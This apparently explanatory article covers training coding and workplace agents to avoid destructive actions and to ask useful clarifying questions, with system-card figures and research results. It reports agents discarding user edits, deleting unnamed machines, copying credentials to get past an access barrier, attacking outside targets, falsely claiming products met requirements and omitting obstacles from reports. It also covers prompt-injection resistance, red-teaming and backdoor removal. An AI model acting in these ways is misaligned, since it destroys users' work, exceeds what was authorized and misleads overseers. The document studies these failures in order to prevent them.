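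The choice of baseline matters when someone other than the agent is changing things. In one of the researchers' test worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a person who will eat it. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as damage, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away. Using what would have happened if the agent had done nothing as the baseline removes that incentive. A coding agent can make the same mistake if it assumes the files should be as it last saw them and undoes the user's later edits.

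The formula requires a list of every state and the routes between them, which nobody has for a real computer. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, learned an approximation from experience. They trained a network to predict which of two observations from a recorded run came first. A change is probably irreversible if one observation always comes first, as an intact vase does before a broken one, and probably reversible if either can come first. They then either penalized the agent during training for actions that looked irreversible or used a filter to block those actions. In some simple tasks, this produced agents that never failed, even without access to the task's reward.

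The network would be less reliable for a coding agent, because it learns from what agents usually do. If they often write reports and never delete them, writing a report will look irreversible. Neither method measures how much a loss matters, so a scratch file and a thesis can count the same. Users also often want an irreversible action, such as sending the email they have just dictated. Building a scenario is easier than measuring reversibility in general, because the trainer already knows which files belong to the user, how much they matter and whether the user wanted them deleted.

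### Conflicting edits in Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to commands that destroy data. One example is `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a run. A likely reason is that the files no longer matched the version the agent had been working from, and discarding the edits was the quickest way to restore it.

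For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI added a second model to reinforcement learning to play the user and make edits that conflicted with the agent's work. OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting them. It also added instructions to Codex's command-line tool telling the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

An agent can earn this reward by never reverting anything, including its own mistakes. OpenAI therefore also trained GPT-5.5, released in April, to undo its own changes after a long run while leaving the simulated user's work in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for both avoiding destructive actions and undoing its own changes. The first row of the table comes from the general test of destructive actions, and the other two come from a harder test with long runs.

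| Score (higher is better) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Undid its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the general test, but in long runs it preserved the user's work even less often. What it learned from conflicting edits apparently didn't carry over to a long cleanup. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score for undoing the agent's own changes almost tripled, while the score for preserving the user's work rose by only 0.04. GPT-5.5 still often damaged the user's work on these difficult tasks.

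Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested and released its models with extra prompting to make them careful about overwriting. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without that prompting, so that the model could work more independently. In the accompanying test, the agent must complete a challenging task in a workspace where OpenAI has planted user changes and data that are easy to overwrite. OpenAI reports one score for leaving them intact and another for both leaving them intact and completing the task correctly. Terra and Luna are the smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family.

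| Model | Avoidance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

A trainer needs both the avoidance score and the combined score. An agent that refused every task would get 1.00 for avoidance and 0 on the combined measure. But the combined measure gives a harmless failure and a destroyed file the same score. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 and Sol both succeeded in 44%, but GPT-5.5 overwrote something in 12% of runs and Sol in 17%. If a harmless failure wasted 10 minutes and an overwrite destroyed 1,000 minutes of work, GPT-5.5 would lose an average of 124 minutes per run (0.12 × 1,000 + 0.44 × 10) and Sol would lose 174 (0.17 × 1,000 + 0.39 × 10).

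How well the training worked depends on whether GPT-5.5 still had its cautious prompt in the comparison. If it did, training replaced most of the prompt's effect. If it didn't, Sol is a little worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites.

### Accidents outside the training scenarios

Overwrite training did not prevent the July 2026 file deletions, which began with a cleanup rather than a conflicting edit. It also did not prevent the incident at OpenAI in which Sol cleaned up three virtual machines that the user hadn't named. Sol had looked for the right machines in only one namespace, a section of a computer system with its own list of names, and it stopped the cleanup after the user objected.

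A habit of asking before every deletion might not have helped, because the user had already approved a deletion. Sol needed to notice that the approval was for different machines.

The same system card describes a similar case that involved no deletion. A remote job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on one machine, copied what it found to another and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized it to move credentials.

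In both cases, something kept the agent from doing what the user had approved, and an unapproved substitute was available. A trainer can reuse this pattern with files, customer records or bank accounts. For the virtual machines, the trainer could put the three named machines in a second namespace and put three similar machines, with work running on them, where the agent will look first.

OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on scenarios of this kind. Each run starts just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, so no compute is used to reach that point. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote these scenarios after Astra's training was complete, so Astra can't have improved by practicing on them. Most of the scenarios had low stakes, and an agent might reasonably try harder to get around a trivial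 barrier than a serious one.

### GPT-6 Astra's results in workplace tasks

OpenAI also placed its models in realistic versions of workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks are deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can still be completed safely.

OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of prompt instructions listing when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without this policy. The table gives the percentage of unintended outcomes. Some categories have higher rates than the overall rate, presumably because each category covers only the tasks where that outcome was possible.

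| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but Astra's by only about an eighth. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so most of Astra's caution seems to be in the model itself and would remain if a developer forgot the prompt. The policy helped most with purchases but did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because the agent doesn't recognize sharing a document too widely as a consequential step, and so doesn't ask first.

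Sol's results also show how much a scenario's difficulty matters. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions on OpenAI's standard test of asking for confirmation during computer use, where the model also has a confirmation policy. But it made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of the adversarial tasks with the policy in its prompt. It nearly always asks when a purchase clearly needs approval, but it asks less reliably when the instructions are ambiguous.

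The table has no completion rates, so some of the improvement could come from agents giving up early. Terra, for example, had a lower overall rate than the larger Sol without the policy (13.5%), although it was slightly worse at avoiding overwrites. A less capable model may sometimes fail before it gets far enough to do harm.

In a product announcement, OpenAI gives figures from what seems to be a different version of the comparison. Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which would put Fable 5.1's rate at a little under half of Sol's.

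The UK AI Security Institute found a weakness in how Astra asks for permission. It gave the model simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the rules more explicitly excluded the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission first (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A simulated user who always answers promptly would never reveal this problem. Trainers should include simulated users who are away from their desks, so that the agent learns to wait for a real answer.

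OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released in November, describes the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Such omissions matter for training because a rater who doesn't know the approved machines were missing has no reason to check which ones the agent deleted.

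Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable. *Overview*, a secondhand summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a destructive-action rate of 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic still reported occasional reckless or destructive actions by the later Mythos 5.

### Searching for scenarios automatically

People who write scenarios by hand tend to think of accidents they have already seen. A second model can look for others. It writes a scenario, the policy attempts it, and a program checks for harm. The second model earns a reward whenever the policy causes harm, and the trainer adds those scenarios to the policy's training. The process repeats as both models improve.

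Rewarding a search only for finding failures can make it repetitive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to ask questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. One version succeeded about 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A search for dangerous deletions could likewise produce many scenarios built around the same misnamed folder. The trainer can counter this by rewarding new kinds of failure more than familiar ones.

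OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train Astra against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. In OpenAI's own tests of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, compared with 96.23% for Sol, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. On attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures count different things, but we would expect a smaller gain against outside attacks if Astra had partly adapted to GPT-Red in particular.

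A model rewarded for causing failures may also write impossible tasks. If every route through a scenario destroys something, the policy will always fail, but it will learn nothing useful. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, trains two agents alongside the generator. One is the policy, or protagonist, and the other is an antagonist that helps to show what is achievable. The generator's reward is an estimate of regret:

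regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

Suppose an agent gets 1 for finishing safely, 0 for failing harmlessly and −1 for destroying the user's data. The regret is 0 if a task is so easy that both agents finish safely, or if it is impossible and both destroy the data. If the antagonist finishes safely and the protagonist destroys the data, the regret is 2. The generator is therefore rewarded for tasks that are possible but that the protagonist can't yet do. As the protagonist improves, easy tasks no longer produce regret, so the generator has to find harder ones.

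Dennis and colleagues used this mainly to generate mazes, and agents trained on them handled unfamiliar mazes better than agents trained on randomly generated ones. The method can miss harmful irreversible actions when both agents share a bad habit. If both delete whichever machine has the most similar name, for example, the regret is 0 and the generator isn't rewarded for producing that scenario. Using a different model as the antagonist, or giving the antagonist a cautious prompt, would make shared habits less likely.

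Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how reliable adversarial search can make a model (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). A language model continued pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Injuries stood in for a disaster that must never happen. Contractors searched for passages with injuries that the classifier would accept, sometimes using a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on the passages they found.

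After this training, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But on ordinary story excerpts, the training made no measurable difference. The original classifier had already reduced the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was close to the smallest rate the researchers could measure. They later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal, since random sampling still found failures and some of the remaining ones were egregious.

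The Redwood result is a reason for trainers of coding agents not to treat longer searches for failures as proof of fewer accidents. Training on the results of a search may remove the failures that contractors or an attacking model find easily but leave the ones that ordinary users run into. Adding scenarios based on actual incidents gives some protection against this.

### Situations that nobody can build

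Some hard states are difficult to reproduce. A trainer can't let an agent move real customers' savings, and can't convincingly fake a company with ten years of email. One partial solution is to have a second language model make up the output of the agent's commands, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its tests of Astra. This can simulate a bank or a foreign data center in text, but over a long run the made-up outputs may start to contradict one another.

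*Worst-case guarantees* (Christiano, 2019) proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the agent has found the last copy of a hospital's records and believes nobody is watching", without producing the files and messages that would put the agent there. An overseer then estimates how the model would act in that situation, if possible by examining the model's internal workings, and training penalizes the model if the predicted behavior is bad.

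Hubinger (2019) developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The quantity to reduce is roughly

P(the described situation occurs) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given that it occurs)

The first factor plays the same role as p in the rule for when a behavior is worthwhile, and it keeps training from concentrating on absurd situations. The second factor is harder to estimate because there is no rollout to examine. Asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute, since a model can describe careful behavior and then act carelessly. The overseer needs to predict actions from the model's internals, and current tools for that are limited.

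Latent adversarial training is a practical approximation. While the network processes an ordinary input, the trainer searches for changes to the numbers inside it that bring out the bad behavior, and then trains the model to behave well despite them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used this to remove backdoors, which are bad behaviors that appear only in response to a secret trigger. It worked even though the trainer did not know the trigger and so could not have constructed the situation that sets off the behavior.

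That experiment concerned written answers, and its lessons may not transfer to agents that work for hours. An altered internal state also may not match any situation the agent could meet. Training against such states could make the agent cautious for no reason, and a trainer can't inspect them, as they could a planted folder, to see whether caution was right. For most deletions, messages and payments, a trainer can build the situation and should try that first.

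### A checklist for a usable scenario

A scenario is ready for training if it meets four requirements. The case of the virtual machines can serve as an example for each.

1. **The agent has a plausible reason to act.** The user wants three machines deleted to save money, and three machines with similar names are in plain view. Without such a reason, the agent will almost never do the harmful thing, and most groups of rollouts will be silent. The scenario also shouldn't look like a trap, because models sometimes recognize tests.
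2. **There is a safe way to finish.** The named machines exist in the second namespace, and the simulated user can say where to find them. If stopping were the only harmless option, the agent would learn to abandon any task that involved deletion.
3. **A program can detect the harm.** Software compares the running processes and working copies on the other machines before and after the run. For messages and money, it can read the outgoing mail and the account balance. It should count a destructive command even if the trainer has secretly kept a backup, because the agent didn't know about it.
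4. **The scenario has a matched pair.** This is a nearly identical scenario in which the careful behavior is unnecessary. Here the three named machines are where the agent first looks, and it should delete them without asking again.

The fourth requirement is the easiest to neglect, and a simple example shows its effect. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing safely and −1 for destroying the wrong machine, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. An agent that never asks gets −1 when the names are missing and 1 when they are present. An agent that always asks gets 0.9 in both cases. An agent that asks only when the names are missing gets 0.9 when they are missing and 1 when they are present.

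If training includes only the version with missing names, the last two agents tie at 0.9, and training doesn't discourage always asking. With both versions in equal numbers, the agent that asks selectively averages 0.95 and comes out ahead. In GRPO, this difference appears only in groups where the names are present, so the trainer has to run both versions.

The agent must also be able to find out which version it is in. Here it can list the machines and check whether the names match. If the versions differed only in a fact hidden from the agent, such as whether the user had privately changed their mind, the agent could only learn to act the same way in both.

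## Rating a clarifying question by what follows from it

A program can score the virtual-machine scenario because it can list the machines before and after the run. Most requests that call for a question don't leave a result that can be checked this way. A user who wants parking "near 72nd St" has a particular city in mind, and a program can't look it up. To learn whether asking is better than guessing, the trainer needs to know what the user would have replied and what the agent would have done with the reply. Counterfactual rating simulates both.

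### Why raters prefer an answer

The parking request comes from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 600 OpenAssistant queries. More than 23% lacked information needed for a good answer. GPT-4, then a leading model, usually answered such queries directly or hedged with a long reply covering several possibilities, and rarely asked a short question.

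The researchers suspect that this comes from how raters work. A rater usually sees only a request and two replies, so an answer looks useful even if it is wrong for this user. A question helps in a later turn that the rater never sees, while its drawback is visible at once. The rater also has to guess what the user meant. If the rater assumes New York, a list of Manhattan garages looks correct and a question about the city looks like a delay.

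Herlihy and colleagues call a model's default mix of answering, hedging and asking its "conversational prior", and call that prior miscalibrated when it doesn't suit what users need. They demonstrated this miscalibration in GPT-4 but did not test its cause with a rating experiment. Experiments that change only how questions are rated give more direct evidence of the cause.

### Simulating the user's reply

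Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation continue before anyone judges it. They worked with short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have more than one correct answer. A question about football, for example, may be about soccer or the American game. Their method has five steps:

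1. Collect the possible readings. The datasets list the answers that different annotators found, and each distinct answer stands for one simulated user who expects it.
2. Sample several possible first turns from the model: six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each question, have every simulated user write a reply that fits the answer they expect.
4. Have a model answer the original question in light of each reply.
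5. Score each first turn by the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

The researchers used the scores to compare first turns, then trained on these comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely without fitting a separate reward model. They used a small trained model as the simulated user during training and GPT-4 during testing, so the policy couldn't do well just by adapting to one simulator.

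The table shows results on 1,960 test questions for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of expected answers that it gives.

| Behavior and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on one-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
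| Always asks, trained on simulated replies | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, trained on simulated replies | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The one-turn ratings came from a reward model fitted to 3.8 million ordinary comparisons. The models in the middle three rows always ask a question, so differences between those rows reflect the quality of the questions. Simulated replies beat one-turn ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points, and for Llama 3 the one-turn ratings were slightly worse than no ratings. This supports the suspicion that a rater who sees only one turn has trouble recognizing a good question.

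The method was less successful at teaching the model when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask gave direct answers to 44% of questions and scored 24.3. Choosing at random, with the same share of direct answers, would have scored 23.4.

Always asking also helped on questions with only one correct answer, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But their simulated users know the answer they expect, and a reply can hint at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, which doesn't remove weaker hints. Someone who types a factual question into Google usually doesn't know the answer, so real users' replies would probably help less.

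### Counting votes or averaging satisfaction

How the trainer combines the simulated users' results can reverse the verdict. Suppose 60% of users mean A and 40% mean B. A direct answer assumes A, so it serves 60% of users. A question serves 95% of each group, and in the other 5% of cases the agent misunderstands the reply. Out of 100 users, the results are:

| Users | Served either way | Served only by the answer | Served only by the question | Served by neither |
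|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean A | 57 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean B | 0 | 0 | 38 | 2 |

If each user votes for the first turn that served them, and ties go to the direct answer, answering wins 62 votes (57 + 3 + 2) to 38. If the trainer counts satisfied users instead, asking wins 95 to 60.

The vote goes wrong because 57 users would get the right answer either way but still vote against asking, to save one turn. Each of their votes cancels the vote of someone who would get the wrong answer without the question, because votes don't record how strongly a user prefers an option. Reward models rank options by Borda count for the same reason. If those 57 users abstained, asking would win by 38 to 3.

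In their text, Zhang and colleagues describe their aggregation as picking the response that the most annotators prefer, which sounds like a vote. Their formula, however, averages correct final answers over all simulated users and applies the tie rule only when two averages are equal, so it would favor asking in this example. A trainer who implements the method from the text alone could train the opposite behavior.

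The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that it ignores the time a question takes, so asking scores higher even if it raises the share of satisfied users only from 60% to 61%. The trainer can fix this by scoring both options in minutes lost. Suppose a wrong guess wastes an hour and a question takes two minutes. Answering immediately satisfies 60% of users and loses an average of 24 minutes, while asking first loses an average of 5 if it satisfies 95%.

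The formula's other weakness is that it counts every reading equally, however many people mean it. With two readings, a direct answer to the more common one scores 50% whether 60% or 99% of users mean it. At 99%, the formula would still favor asking the question, by 95% to 50%, although answering at once would serve 99% of real users. Weighting each simulated user by how common their reading is would correct this.

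### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Writing a document or a program often takes more than one exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a response by simulating several conversations that could follow it:

reward of a response = average over simulated continuations of R(whole conversation)

R is task success, minus a penalty for the amount of text, plus a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. For each response, the researchers simulated three continuations of at most two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

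In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another response asked about the user's preferences first. A model that rated helpfulness scored the code higher. A test of correctness gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher when two or three further turns were simulated.

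Training Llama 3.1 8B this way raised the share of its final programs that passed their tests to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. Accuracy on math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, people spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions.

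Some of the change may come from the interactivity rating, which can reward a question even when the reply is useless. Wu and colleagues tested their coding-trained model on a separate set of clear and ambiguous questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If fewer than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous, the trained model makes the wrong choice more often than the original. The training may still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary question usually wastes less time than a wrong guess.

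Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, limit unnecessary questions by giving some simulated users limited patience. They start from a standard definition in decision theory:

value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the reply − expected utility of the best action now

In the example with readings A and B, the value is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 before subtracting the user's time. To measure something similar in training, the researchers take a detailed description of an image, hide some of the details and turn the rest into a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what is asked. Its reward is the share of hidden details that appear in its final description. Because the user may stop answering at any time, the assistant does better if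 it asks about important details first. The type of wood in a table matters for a furniture advertisement but hardly matters for a picture of a family at breakfast.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way, then tested it in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, people produced images closer to the reference, with fewer questions and in less time. Participants could write their own requests and decide when to stop, so this is good evidence that skills learned from simulated replies carry over to real users, at least for describing images.

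A trainer can also grade a question without simulating the rest of the conversation. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without it)

In one of their examples, a user asks for the amount of a tax loss, and the table gives figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user restates the request, which helps very little. If it instead asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year. If that reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.95, the gain is ln(0.95 / 0.4), or about 0.86.

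A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. When the researchers used the policy itself, the scoring standard changed during training, and the final F1 score was 0.607 instead of 0.795.

Scoring replies improves questions but can't make a model start asking, because a rollout without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore added a rule that rewards asking when a dataset label says the query is ambiguous and penalizes asking when it isn't. Without the rule, the policy asked on 17% of ambiguous queries and 4% of clear ones. With the rule, it asked on 87% and 26%. They trained each version only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

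### Ratings given after the consequences

Some advice seems helpful until the user acts on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. The user needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, and only the assistant can see the products' features. When the assistant was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, it learned to falsely claim that products met the user's requirements. Ratings went up while users' results got worse.

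The researchers' remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates the purchase and its result, and the rater sees whether the television really has 8K resolution. In a study with 200 people, the two ways of training gave these results:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
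| Users' immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Users' rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so they could not have shown which assistant was better. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of a conversation's value. The foresight value depends on what the rater believes after talking to the assistant, so the assistant can raise it by making false claims. The hindsight value comes from simulating the outcome without those claims as input. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant has no incentive to distort the user's expectations, because they don't affect the simulated outcome.

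This experiment was about truthful advice, not clarifying questions, but the same step should help with questions. A guess that looked efficient gets a low rating once the rater sees that the user meant something else.

Rating imagined outcomes is an older idea. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical behavior for a person to score before the agent has tried it. In simulated tests, including a car-racing game, ReQueST produced accurate reward models with fewer requests for feedback than earlier methods needed. It could also teach the reward model about unsafe states without putting the agent in them. The trainer had to balance realistic examples against informative ones, and the best balance differed between tasks. The method also assumes that a person can score the behavior they see, which is harder for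 a long coding session than for a car leaving the track.

A trainer who sees the outcome of one choice may still not know how the alternative would have turned out. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so their later ratings could not show whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. To compare asking with answering, or acting with declining, a trainer has to simulate both.

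### Branching from one decision

The most direct way to simulate both asking and answering is to save the conversation just before the decision and continue it several times each way. The average result after asking minus the average result after answering estimates the question's value at that point.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, rated clarifying questions this way for agents that book restaurants, hotels and trains. Software randomly replaced some of the simulated user's sentences with a marker saying they were inaudible. The researchers then ran alternative continuations from 150 places where this seemed to have removed something the agent needed. Restoring the missing reply raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. Asking the user to repeat it once, at that place, recovered 41% of this gain, while asking after every missing sentence recovered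 only 12%. The 41% may be too high, because one request recovered 25% at the 105 places that passed a later check of the labels.

This fits another of their results, in which a prompt warning the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often when a reply was missing a sentence, but changed success by less than 2 points. An agent can easily learn to ask more without learning which detail is still missing.

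If about half of all continuations succeed and a question adds 4.5 percentage points (41% of 11), a trainer would need about 1,000 continuations of each kind at a single decision for the difference to be twice its standard error. Branching is therefore better for measuring large effects, or averages over many decisions, than for judging each question separately.

Bao and colleagues avoid this extra work by reusing ordinary rollouts. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what information is missing and what it has tried. When different rollouts of the same task reach matching descriptions, the method compares what the agent did next and how each rollout ended. This comparison assigns credit to individual actions, in addition to the single advantage that GRPO assigns to the whole rollout.

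With a simulated user who lost 40% of sentences, the researchers' 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. GRPO reached only 60.1% when the agent wrote the same descriptions but training did not use them to compare actions, so writing the descriptions does not explain the improvement. The method still needs someone to decide which parts of the description must match, and the researchers did this separately for each kind of task.

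### Lucky guesses and rare losses

Showing raters the outcome can also bias their comparisons. An agent that guesses A is right 60% of the time, and when it is right, the guess looks better than a question because it is faster. If each comparison shows only one simulated user, the direct answer wins 62% of comparisons, as in the vote. A reward model fitted to those comparisons will favor guessing, even though every rater saw the true outcome.

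The trainer can prevent this by testing both first turns on the same group of users and averaging the results before choosing a winner. In the example, the chance of correctly preferring the question rises quickly with the size of the group:

| Simulated users per comparison | Chance that the question wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 96% |

Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over possible outcomes. This avoids rewarding luck as long as the trainer calculates the average before anyone states a preference. The simulated users should also reflect what the agent could have known. If the conversation already made clear that the user meant B, training with a simulated group in which 60% mean A would reward the wrong behavior.

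Small groups of simulated futures work here because a wrong guess is common. In the folder example, where it is rare, three futures (the number *CollabLLM* uses) would include a wrong path only about 3% of the time, and the trainer would again need about 300 futures to be fairly sure of seeing one. Rating a single response would then take about 1,200 model calls instead of 12, if each future lasts two turns and each turn needs one call to the simulated user and one to the agent.

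Choosing the hidden fact takes far fewer simulations than waiting for it to occur. The trainer can simulate both confirming first and deleting immediately, once with the path wrong and once with it right. The trainer then compares the two actions in each case and weights the cases by how often they naturally occur, which gives the correct gain of 9 minutes from four simulations. The estimate of p can be rough, as long as it falls on the right side of the 1-in-1,000 threshold. But the trainer has to think of the wrong path. If the simulator defaults to putting users' folders where they should be, it may never produce one unprompted, even in 300 attempts.

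Scoring replies directly also saves computation, since it needs only two probability calculations per question. Even so, Li and colleagues took about 22 hours to train their 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, which are powerful AI chips. A trainer can reduce computation further by simulating futures only when the agent is uncertain or about to do something irreversible.

### Users who are too cooperative

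All these methods depend on how the simulated user replies, and language models tend to play users who are unusually easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with real customers. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, while 15.3% of people's were. A model built to imitate users gave nearly twice as many details per message, such as order numbers, as people did. Real customers were also less polite than simulated ones.

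Cooperative simulated users make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. This hardly matters when the agent is very uncertain what the user means. If 60% of users mean A, then with the earlier figures in minutes, asking is worthwhile as long as the agent succeeds after more than about 63% of its questions. If 90% of users mean A, that threshold rises to about 93%. An agent trained with a simulator in which it succeeds after 95% of its questions will then learn to ask. With real users the rate might be only 85%, in which case the agent should answer at once.

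Some researchers are trying to build better user simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations, including people's explanations of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the reply. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the models behave more realistically. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with people. That effect matters more to a trainer than whether the simulator sounds human.

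Training with more difficult users may not be enough, though. Bao and colleagues used GRPO to train agents on users who gave incomplete replies. When tested with such users, these agents did no better than agents trained on ideal users, allowing for normal variation between runs. Starting with complete replies and gradually removing more sentences didn't reliably help either. The agents improved when training gave more precise credit to individual actions. The missing sentences in these experiments also left a visible marker, whereas a real user who forgets to mention a date leaves no sign of it, so the agent has to notice the gap itself.

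### Success rate and net value

A benchmark that reports only how often the agent understood the user will favor agents that ask too much. *RegretBench*, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, subtracts the cost of getting there. Each task has an ambiguous request and several possible intentions, one of which the simulated user has in mind. The score for a conversation is

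net value = 1 if the agent identifies the right intention, otherwise 0 − cost of the text it produced − penalties

The penalties apply to questions that don't help distinguish the intentions and to questions asked after the answer is already clear. Regret is the net value of a reference strategy minus the model's net value. The reference strategy plans its questions using the benchmark's own list of intentions, so it represents a strong standard but not the best possible conversation.

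The table shows five of the models, in order of success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Average turns | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.658 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.236 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.566 |

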